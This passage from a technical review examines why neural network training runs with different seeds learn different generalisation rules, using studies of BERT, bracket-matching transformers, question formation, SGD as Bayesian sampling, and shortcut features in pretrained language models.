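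This is usually called *underspecification*, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere. This is a stronger condition than having ambiguous training data. For example, Shah and colleagues' main slab data were ambiguous, but the networks consistently relied on the same feature.

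### A barrier between two groups of runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used McCoy and colleagues' networks to investigate whether the runs form distinct groups. They took two trained networks with weights θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> and moved in a straight line from one to the other, through the blended weights

αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>,

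with α between 0 and 1. At each step they measured the loss L on ordinary MNLI examples. The *barrier* between the two networks is the largest value along the line of

L(αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>) − [αL(θ<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − α)L(θ<sub>B</sub>)],

or how far the loss rises above a straight-line average of its values at the two ends.

The researchers compared the five networks that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Straight paths between networks in the same group had little or no loss barrier, while paths between the two groups tended to cross a clear one. When the researchers sorted the networks into two clusters using a related measure, cluster membership predicted accuracy on HANS much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. The measure used only in-distribution examples, so the loss on those examples can reveal differences in out-of-distribution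 behaviour.

Networks in both clusters tended to use shortcuts. Those in the smaller cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. Networks in the larger cluster did better when the second sentence rearranged the words of the first, but they tended to accept any complete clause that the first sentence contained. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", such a network might infer that the artist slept. Unlike the smaller cluster's shortcut, this one requires some knowledge of phrase structure. The boundary between the clusters was gradual, and networks near it behaved a little like those on the other side.

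Accuracy on MNLI also differed significantly between the clusters, so at least a small part of the ordinary variation is real.

Juneja and colleagues found two clusters again when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions. As training continued, some networks near the boundary moved into the better cluster, but those in the middle of the worse cluster moved further from the better one. Longer training would therefore probably not have brought those networks into the better cluster.

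These regions are separate only along straight lines. Other researchers have found that curved paths usually connect trained networks without raising the loss. Image classifiers also seem to vary less between runs than text classifiers. Their runs usually end up in a single region once researchers match up equivalent neurons, which can appear in a different order in each network. When Juneja and colleagues tried the same matching on their text classifiers, it produced no reordering, so differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers.

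### Counting brackets or nesting them

Nobody can list every rule that fits MNLI. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) chose a task with two known candidate rules. The input is a string of opening and closing brackets, and the network answers yes or no. The *equal-count* rule says yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The *nested* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

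The string (()()) satisfies both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, (()(( satisfies neither, and ))(( satisfies only the equal-count rule. The training set had 200,000 strings of the first two types and none of the third, so both rules classify it perfectly. The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings of the third type. A network that only counts accepts all of them, while one that follows the nested rule rejects them all.

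Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads (components that control how much the network draws on each position in the text) and the strength of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, they used five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Every network reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. The table shows how many followed each rule on the third type of string.

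| Layers | Runs | Equal-count | First bracket only | Nested, at least 90% of the time | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | about 2 | 0 | 15 | about 73 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 13 | 57 |

The equal-count column includes two-layer networks that gave the nested answer less than 20% of the time and three-layer networks that gave it less than 10% of the time.

The 18 networks in the third column output yes whenever an unfamiliar string starts with an opening bracket. On the training distribution, this rule would give the wrong answer for half of the strings that should get a no, so the networks must do something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early training survives and determines the output on unfamiliar strings. All 18 networks come from the 30 one-layer runs without weight decay, which fits this explanation because weight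 decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer reduce the loss.

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, and a map of the networks' answers does show clusters, but about 130 of the 180 deeper networks lie between the two rules. Only three of all 270 networks rejected every string of the third type. Some may have needed more training, since the nested rule generally took longer to learn and only 53% of the networks settled near either rule before training ended.

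### What changed the choice of rule

The number of layers had a large effect. None of the one-layer networks learned the nested rule, and two-layer networks favoured it more than three-layer networks did.

Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule, but two-layer networks towards the nested rule. With the strongest weight decay, all the two-layer runs ended up closer to the nested rule. The nested rule is longer to write in an ordinary programming language because it adds a condition to the equal-count rule. Weight decay therefore did not consistently favour the shorter program. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings.

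The seeds for initial weights and data order mattered about equally, while the number of attention heads made no detectable difference. Changing either seed while keeping the other settings fixed often changed out-of-distribution accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90 points. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM gave the nested answer more than 60% of the time, so none learned the equal-count rule.

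The networks' internal activity on ordinary strings gave some indication of which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. In some attention heads, attention to a position depended on whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones by that point. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% gave the nested answer more than half the time. About a third of the networks that behaved this way had no such head, so its absence is weaker evidence.

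Predictions based on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay were better than those based on these heads, as long as the predictor had already seen other runs with the same settings. In Li and colleagues' test, a predictor using the settings ranked a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen other one 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a predictor using these heads. For a combination of layers and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the rates were 54%, close to chance, using the settings and 73% using the heads.

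However, the heads do not always produce the behaviour they predict. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head followed the nested rule less often, as expected, but networks with another type followed it more often. Heads of the second type were a sign that a network had learned the nested rule, even though they interfered with applying it.

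### Runs that keep switching between rules

A network's rule can also change during a run. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used the question task that Ahuja and colleagues had studied. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fit both rules.

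The networks also had to copy statements, and this part of the data affected which rule they learned. Statements with a clause in the middle, such as the one about the unicorn, encouraged the hierarchical rule, while those with the clause at the end encouraged the linear rule. Qin and colleagues made five mixtures of the two types and trained 50 networks on each mixture, each with a different seed.

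They tested each network every 2,000 steps over a run of 300,000 steps. To measure how much its out-of-distribution accuracy moved around, they calculated

TV = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>t</sub> |Acc<sub>t</sub> − Acc<sub>t−1</sub>|,

where Acc<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy at test t and |T| is the number of tests. A run whose accuracy never changes scores 0, and one that jumps between 0% and 100% at every test scores 1.

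Every run reached 100% in-distribution accuracy, with similar and steady training losses. Out-of-distribution accuracy stabilized in some runs but kept swinging widely in others. With these five mixtures, every stable run ended at either 0%, having fully learned the linear rule, or 100%, having fully learned the hierarchical rule. When a tenth of the copied statements encouraged the linear rule, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%.

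An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stops. A single test at the end would make the network look as if it had partly learned one rule, when it may have been switching between two. Qin and colleagues found a clear split between high and low scores only after excluding the unstable runs. Some of the bracket networks in the "in between" column, which had shorter training, may also have been switching between rules.

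On the original version of the dataset, every run, whatever its seed, had 0% out-of-distribution accuracy by the time the training loss levelled off. All the networks had learned the linear rule first, and some began to move towards the hierarchical one only afterwards.

Stable training does not guarantee that a network learns a rule that works for new sentences. Qin and colleagues varied how many different sentence structures appeared among the copied statements, all of which had a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With five to about 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

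### Can data order alone split the runs?

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained networks to say whether two objects in an image are identical, and found that some runs generalized worse than others with the same setup. The best results came from a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images and fine-tuned on pairs of squiggly outlines. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. But one of the five runs did substantially worse on all three unfamiliar types of image. Two of the five runs of a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters also did far worse than the others.

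Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the split to data order, because every run started from the same pretrained weights. But they also added a new classifier on top, and if its initial weights were random, as is usual, the runs differed in more than data order. The bracket experiment gives better evidence, because Li and colleagues kept the initial weights fixed and found that changing the data order could change a network's behaviour.

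Five runs are also too few to estimate precisely how common the bad outcome is. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from below 1% to about 70%.

### When every run agrees

In some of the same experiments, the seed made almost no difference. All 100 BERT networks failed on passives, and all 60 one-layer bracket networks with weight decay learned equal-count. None of Qin and colleagues' 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle. They didn't reliably learn the linear rule either. When they had only statements with a clause at the end to copy, they scored about 25% out-of-distribution, close to guessing. When 1% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the runs consistently learned the linear rule.

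This agreement is stronger evidence when there are more runs. If 60 out of 60 networks learn the same rule, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such runs would learn a different one. With only ten runs, as in Scimeca and colleagues' comparison of visual features, even if all ten agreed, up to a quarter of such runs could still learn a different rule at the same confidence level.

The random seed tended to matter most when two rules were in close competition. Some three-layer bracket networks learned the equal-count rule and others learned the nested rule, while one-layer networks with weight decay did not split this way. Question-forming networks varied more across seeds when trained on mixed data than when one type of copied statement dominated. Variation therefore depends on the combination of network, data and training settings as well as the task, which affects what we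 can infer from it about the strength of a simplicity prior.

### Larger models

The largest networks in these experiments have roughly 100 million weights, far fewer than today's leading language models. Li and colleagues write that scale reduces the effect of random variation without eliminating it, and they mention this as an obstacle to extending their method. Their own bracket networks have at most about 150,000 weights, too few to test the claim.

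Fine-tuning experiments also leave out variation from pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained network. McCoy and colleagues expected their BERT networks to differ even more if each had been pretrained separately. In 2021, Sellam and others repeated BERT's pretraining and released 25 versions of the model. Qin and colleagues report that repeating pretraining can significantly change performance on later tasks. A study of how seeds affect a large language model would therefore have to repeat its pretraining as well, which takes much more computation than fine-tuning one model 100 times.

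## Does variation between seeds count against a sharp simplicity prior?

Some BERT runs and bracket networks learn different rules depending on the seed. This suggests that their preference for simplicity is weak, since one might expect a strong preference to produce the simpler rule from every seed. The strength of this preference is how *sharp* the prior is, meaning how much a small difference in complexity changes a rule's weight. Whether the inference holds depends on how a learner gets from a prior to a single rule.

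### From a split to a number of bits

A learner that always takes the shortest rule that fits its data will learn the same rule every time, even if the runner-up is only one bit longer. A learner that *samples* picks each fitting rule with a probability proportional to its prior weight. Under a 2<sup>−L</sup> prior, the odds in favour of rule A over rule B are

2<sup>L<sub>B</sub> − L<sub>A</sub></sup> to 1.

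The odds are 2 to 1 if B is one bit longer and about 1,000 to 1 if it is ten bits longer. More examples from the same source don't change these odds when both rules get every training label right.

The calculation also works backwards. If 70% of runs learn A and 30% learn B, the implied difference is log<sub>2</sub>(70/30), or about 1.2 bits. The precision of this figure depends on the number of runs:

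| Runs that learn A | Implied preference for A, in bits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.8 |
| 70 of 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

When all runs agree, they give only a lower limit on the strength of the preference. Agreement in 60 out of 60 runs implies a preference of at least 4.3 bits, and establishing a preference of ten bits would take about 3,070 runs without an exception.

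Twenty of the three-layer bracket networks learned the equal-count rule and 13 learned the nested rule. This implies a preference of 0.6 bits for equal-count, with an interval from 0.5 bits in favor of nested to 1.8 bits in favor of equal-count. The estimate is crude because it leaves out the 57 networks in between and pools runs with different weight decay. But it is much smaller than the difference in program length. One extra character of Python is 8 bits, or odds of 256 to 1, and checking the nesting takes several more characters than comparing two counts. A learner that sampled rules by the length of their Python programs would almost never have learned the nested rule, so the split is good evidence that these networks don't sample rules that way.

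Variation between seeds is much weaker evidence against simplicity priors in general. Suppose a rule of length L bits has weight 2<sup>−βL</sup>, where β measures how sharp the prior is and equals 1 in the standard version. The log odds between two rules are then β times their difference in length, and we can infer only this product from how the seeds split between them. A preference of 1.2 bits could come from a standard prior and a length difference of 1.2 bits, or from a nearly flat prior with a β of 0.01 and a difference of 120 bits.

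### A rule in a seed experiment is a group of functions

Li and colleagues counted a bracket network as nested if it gave the nested answer on at least 90% of the test strings. Many different functions meet this condition, and their prior probabilities add up. If one function produces behaviour A, and 1,000 functions that are each ten bits longer produce behaviour B, the two behaviours are about equally likely under the prior, even though the short function is about 1,000 times as likely as any one of the longer ones.

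For the same reason, a prior can give each simple function more weight than each complex one and still not produce simple functions most of the time. Mingard and colleagues found this when they widened the spread of initial weights.

Variation between seeds doesn't by itself show that a network lacks a strong prior towards simple functions. Drawing random weights with the spread usually used for initialisation showed that networks with seven binary inputs had such a prior. But when these networks were trained from 1,000 random starting points on the same 64 training examples, they learned many different functions. The most common one was typically simpler than the target.

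Similarly, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that each solution of a certain quality can occupy a small region of parameter space as long as there are many such solutions.

### Are trained networks like random samples?

Reading a split as a number of bits assumes that training samples rules in proportion to their weight. This is not obvious, since training is designed to minimise a loss, but some theory supports it. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, note that the equation for SGD closely resembles one that physicists use to describe a particle jostled by random collisions. A process that follows the physicists' equation at the right temperature ends up in each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum. SGD would match this process only if the noise from its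 random batches were equally strong in all directions and constant during training.

Real runs may also be too short to sample among distant minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as first moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around near it. Such a run samples only the area around one optimum. Which optimum it reaches, and so perhaps which rule it learns, depends on its starting point and the path it took.

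The main experimental evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They trained a fully connected network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. They recorded its answers on 100 other images and treated each list of answers as a function. About 10<sup>30</sup> such lists are possible. They used a million runs to estimate how often training produced each common function.

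They compared these frequencies with what random sampling would give, meaning drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training set. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they used a *Gaussian process*, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of frequencies were similar, typically agreeing within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for random samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and several variants of SGD. They conclude that the preference for functions that generalise is mostly present before training, and that the optimiser has a secondary effect.

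A tenfold discrepancy is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it amounts to 3.3 bits. The 70 to 30 split implied a preference of only 1.2 bits, so a discrepancy that large could create or reverse the split. Ordinary settings also matter at this level. With one variant of SGD, changing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the size of regions in parameter space. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function occupies a vastly larger region than another, its basin is probably larger too. They say this argument works only when the differences in size outweigh everything else that influences training. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, which made the differences smaller, trained networks had an error of 13.4%, compared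 with 5.8% for random samples. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. If different seeds learn two rules about equally often, the regions for those rules presumably don't differ much in size either, so random sampling should be least reliable as a guide to training in such cases.

The 100 test images also came from the same source as the training images. Two networks that agreed on all 100 counted as the same function, even if they would have disagreed on every out-of-distribution image. Testing more inputs quickly takes far more compute, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required. The experiment therefore supports the sampling picture for in-distribution answers, but doesn't show whether it holds for inputs where a shortcut and a general rule disagree.

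### The dispute over random sampling

Other researchers have compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones without relying on infinite width. Much of this work concerns the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights until a network fitted its training set. These networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. Making the networks wider helped SGD, which found solutions with larger margins, but did not help random sampling. Random sampling is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples and two classes.

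Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the small training sets caused the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. The technique walks randomly through the settings, steering away from accuracies it has already visited often, so that it also reaches the rare settings that fit all the training data. The largest run took 645 hours. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of their basic network on handwritten digits.

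| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

The difference generally shrank with more data across three networks and two datasets, with some exceptions. For example, a deeper network's difference on digits grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. They also object that infinite-width results like those of Mingard and colleagues do not directly apply to practical networks, although their own networks, which have two-valued weights, are unusual too.

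The trend is less reassuring for a choice between two rules. More images presumably narrow the difference between random samples and trained networks because they leave fewer ways to answer new images from the same source, but they can't separate two rules that agree on that source. In that respect, even a training set of a million images resembles the small-data case, where the difference was largest.

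Random sampling can also be provably worse than training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the task is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements. As the width grows, random weights that fit the measurements become no better at predicting the rest than random weights chosen without looking at the data. But as the depth grows, their predictions become perfect, at least for linear networks with suitably normalised weights. Gradient descent did well in both cases in the paper's experiments. Whether training resembles sampling may therefore depend on the network's width and depth.

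Even if training picked each function exactly as often as random sampling does, this would show only that any preference for simple functions already exists in the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. We would still need separate evidence that the functions it picks are simpler than the alternatives. Mingard and colleagues found some in their digit experiment, where the more probable functions tended to be less complex. But they measured complexity on the test images, so this evidence also covers only the training distribution.

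### Other reasons why runs differ

At least five explanations could account for a split between seeds, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The two rules are almost equally complex | Making one of them slightly more complex brings nearly all runs into agreement |
| The prior is flat | Runs stay split even if one rule becomes much more complex |
| Local minima trap runs | The starting weights largely decide the rule, and longer training does not change it |
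| The order of the data steers runs | Runs with the same starting weights split, but stop doing so if every step uses the whole training set |
| Training stopped too early | The split changes as training continues |

McCoy and colleagues combine two of these. They think the loss probably has many local minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases, and suggest that stronger biases may be needed to make runs agree. The loss barriers between groups of their BERT networks support the idea that runs get trapped, although curved paths may go around those barriers. It is harder to infer that the biases are weak, because a trapped run can't reach the simpler rule however strongly the learner is biased toward it. For example, the transformer that failed to learn odd and even strings was trained explicitly to minimise description length and still missed a far shorter solution.

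A near tie between two rules probably doesn't explain the variation between BERT runs. Two natural rules rarely predict equally well, and small differences add up. If one rule needs a thousandth of a bit less per label, it needs 100 bits less over 100,000 examples, and a learner that sampled rules by their total description length would practically never choose the other. The two main groups of BERT networks differed significantly in ordinary accuracy, so such a learner would probably have ended up in the same group every time. Each run also made only three passes through the data, so the variation could come from unfinished training as well as from runs getting trapped.

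Changing the data order could change which rule the bracket networks learned, even when the starting weights stayed the same. The result can also depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues found that one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule had often passed through a phase in which their answers to unfamiliar strings matched the first-bracket rule. If training had stopped then, these runs would have counted as evidence of a different preference.

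The choice of tasks matters too, because researchers who study variation look for settings where runs disagree. In the experiments on forming questions, the mix of copied statements affected which rule networks learned, so the odds must be about even at some mix, whether the prior is sharp or flat. The width of the range of mixes where runs split is better evidence of how sharp the prior is. Under a standard 2<sup>−L</sup> prior, two rules each get at least a tenth of the runs only while their lengths differ by less than 3.2 bits, so a small change in the task should end the disagreement.

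A split therefore limits how strongly a particular training setup prefers one group of functions to another. If 70 of 100 runs learn one rule, the setup prefers that rule by far less than ten bits. But the same learner may have a much stronger preference between two other rules, and a different network may have a much stronger preference between the same two rules, as the one-layer bracket networks with weight decay did. Variation between seeds rules out certain combinations of a code, a degree of sharpness and a sampling learner, such as the one that weighs Python programs, but it does not refute the claim that networks have a simplicity prior.

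### An experiment that varies the difference in complexity

To separate a flat prior from a near tie, researchers would have to change the difference in complexity and see whether the odds follow:

1. Build several training sets, each with two rules that agree on every training input. In a code fixed in advance, the rules should differ by 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits.
2. Train 1,000 networks on each set, changing the starting weights and the data order separately.
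3. Test every network on inputs where the rules disagree, and count the networks that follow neither rule separately.
4. Plot the log odds between the two rules against the difference in bits. The slope is an estimate of β.

The table shows how many of 1,000 runs should learn the longer rule, assuming every run learns one of the two rules and each rule corresponds to a single function.

| Difference in bits | Always the shortest rule | Sampling, β = 1 | Sampling, β = 1/4 | Flat prior, β = 0 |
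|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 333 | 457 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 414 | 500 |
| 4 | 0 | 59 | 333 | 500 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 200 | 500 |

The steps have to be small, because replacing a 5-slab feature with a 7-slab one adds two cut points, or 20 bits at 10 bits each. A learner with a β of 1 would then choose the longer rule about once in a million runs. Giving each feature a single cut point and varying the width of the gap it has to fall in allows finer steps. Halving the gap adds one bit, because the cut point has to be stated twice as precisely.

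A narrower gap also brings the examples closer to the boundary, so the network might avoid that feature because of its smaller margin. Stretching the feature until its gap matches the other's would remove this difference without changing the number of bits, but it would also amplify the feature, so researchers would need to test both the stretched and unstretched versions. If the odds changed with the stretching and not with the bits, availability would be the better explanation.

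Training for longer would test for unfinished runs, and using the whole training set at every step would test for effects of data order. If the line is straight but one behaviour is still favoured when the two rules are equally long, that behaviour may cover more functions or have a larger basin of attraction. A slope near zero could mean that the prior is flat or that the code has little to do with what is simple for the network, so a second code would be worth trying. If the odds didn't follow any reasonable measure of complexity, that would be serious evidence against a simplicity prior.

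The closest existing result is probably the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to transformers, in which the log odds of memorising versus generalising depend on the difference in complexity between the two strategies. Those odds describe how a network's predictions combine the strategies, rather than the share of seeds that learn each one.

For very small networks, researchers could also draw random weights and keep the networks that fit the training set, as Peleg and Hein did. Comparing these networks with trained ones on inputs where the two rules disagree would test the sampling picture out of distribution, which the experiment with 100 digits did not do.

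## Do pretrained language models still take shortcuts?

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, so they had to learn their features and the task from the same examples. A language model starts a new task with many features already in place. During *pretraining*, it learns grammar, word meanings and facts by predicting words in a large body of text. Marty and colleagues argue that complex rules then take fewer bits to add. A pretrained network has already learned part of what the general rule needs, so the new examples have to justify fewer extra bits.

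In the earlier example with a 50-bit shortcut and a 500-bit general rule, the crossover size was about 1,570 examples. If pretraining shortened the general rule to 100 bits, the crossover size would drop to about 175 examples. If it shortened the general rule to less than 50 bits, the shortcut would never be the better choice.

However, if pretraining made both rules 40 bits shorter, the crossover size would not change. Ordinary text also teaches features that can serve as shortcuts, such as the presence of the word "not". Marty and colleagues present the argument as an implication of their framework, but they did not test it because their networks started from random weights.

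### Learning which features matter

In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested how the amount of pretraining affects which rule a language model learns. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes.

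Either of two rules could classify every training sentence correctly. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" somewhere before "a". The verb ending is a linguistic feature, because finding the main verb takes some knowledge of grammar, while the order of "the" and "a" is a surface feature. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. In the test sentences, the two features pointed to opposite answers, so a model's answers showed which rule it was using.

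Most models could learn most of the features when only one of them predicted the label. The exceptions were two linguistic features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. When a surface feature and a linguistic feature were both available, all the models except the public RoBERTa mostly followed the surface feature. The public RoBERTa often chose the linguistic feature but still followed the surface feature much of the time. The models therefore needed far less pretraining text to represent a linguistic feature than to prefer it.

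Warstadt and colleagues also replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the linguistic rule. The last column of the table roughly converts these numbers into description length. It gives the number of bits a two-part code would need to correct the surface rule's mistakes, which is how much longer the linguistic rule could be than the surface rule when the model switched.

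| Words of pretraining text | Share of deciding examples at the switch | Implied extra length of the linguistic rule, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully switched at 1% | over 800 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 300 to 800 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 300 |
| About 30 billion | around 0% | around 0 |

One would expect this if pretraining let the models encode the linguistic rules in fewer bits, although the conversion assumes that the models trade bits against errors as an MDL learner would. The public RoBERTa was also trained on different kinds of text from the other models, so the number of training words may not be the only cause. Program length also explains the preferences poorly. The models strongly favoured capitalisation over linguistic features but rarely relied on sentence length, even though counting words takes about as little code as checking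 for capitals.

Lovering and others (2021) found that they could predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model from how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. Ease of extraction is much the same as availability, measured after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which summarises their result, found a similar bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled answers.

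Early work on larger models found that further training could remove a preference for surface features. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 a few labelled examples in the prompt, chosen so that two features explained the labels equally well. In tasks that compared two sentences, the basic version, davinci, tended to use surface features such as shared words. The version trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, tended to use meaning. The paper suggests that this training may have included similar tasks. If so, the model may have learned which features usually matter in those tasks rather than a general preference for meaning. Both GPT-3 models are long obsolete, as is RoBERTa.

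### Orbits and board games

A pretrained model can also predict very well without learning the compact rule behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Like a language model, it learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, in this case a planet's position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

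Newton's law produces all of these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned to use this law, it should need little extra training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forces in thousands of solar systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula matching its predictions. On five samples of solar systems the program returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three did not even contain the distance. The same search recovered the right law every time from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

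The experiment is good evidence that the transformer did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but it does not identify a simpler rule that the transformer used instead. The search always returns some formula, so the five strange formulas may only mean that the predictions followed no short formula. Vafa and colleagues describe the model as a set of piecemeal heuristics, like those other researchers found in language models doing arithmetic.

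They got closer to identifying a substitute in experiments with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on millions of games until the moves the networks predicted were almost always legal. When they fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. On other new tasks, the networks gave more similar answers for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. So the networks relied at least partly on a coarser description of the game, which is enough to predict the next move but not to answer questions about the whole board. It is unclear whether this description is also shorter, because working out the legal moves still requires knowing much of the board.

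Even so, pretraining helped the transformer judge which colour had more tiles. The pretrained model was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from random weights. This supports the idea of a simpler code, even though the code did not represent the whole board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to two design choices. First, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins lie next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Second, the transformer could look back over a long history of positions, although the last two are enough to predict the next one with Newton's law.

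Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates with some noise added, then tried to read physical quantities from the models' internal activity. The table gives the R² of the best linear readout.

| Positions the transformer can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of positions, the transformers seem to have fitted an ellipse and continued it. This predicted positions more accurately than using the force did, because many noisy points determine an ellipse better than two do. Accuracy could therefore explain why they fitted an ellipse, without a preference for simplicity. The ellipse is also a correct rule for one planet and one sun, and would become a shortcut only if the task included something like a second star. Liu and colleagues expect it to fail on unfamiliar systems but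 did not test this. Their sun always had the same mass, which made the force easier to represent, and reading the force out of a network can't establish that the network uses it.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on the general language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Accuracy was mostly low on the five solar systems tested, but the test doesn't show which rule the models followed. Newer models have since replaced all three.

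### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A language model might also learn to associate the grammatical form of a question with its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts such as the country a city belongs to or the genre of a book. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the original sentences and on altered ones, which had the key words replaced by opposites, used random words of the right part of speech, or followed the pattern of a different type of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers for the models tuned to follow instructions.

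| Weights | Original sentence | Opposite words | Random words | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The models depended on the pattern, which would have made no difference if they had only memorised that Paris goes with France. Nor were they following the meaning, since opposite words should then have changed the answer. The larger models were no better. But the scores for random words show that the pattern alone was not enough.

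It is less clear that the models made a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences, in which one thing merely has some association with another. The wording doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so a sensible learner would also use the pattern, which is the only clue.

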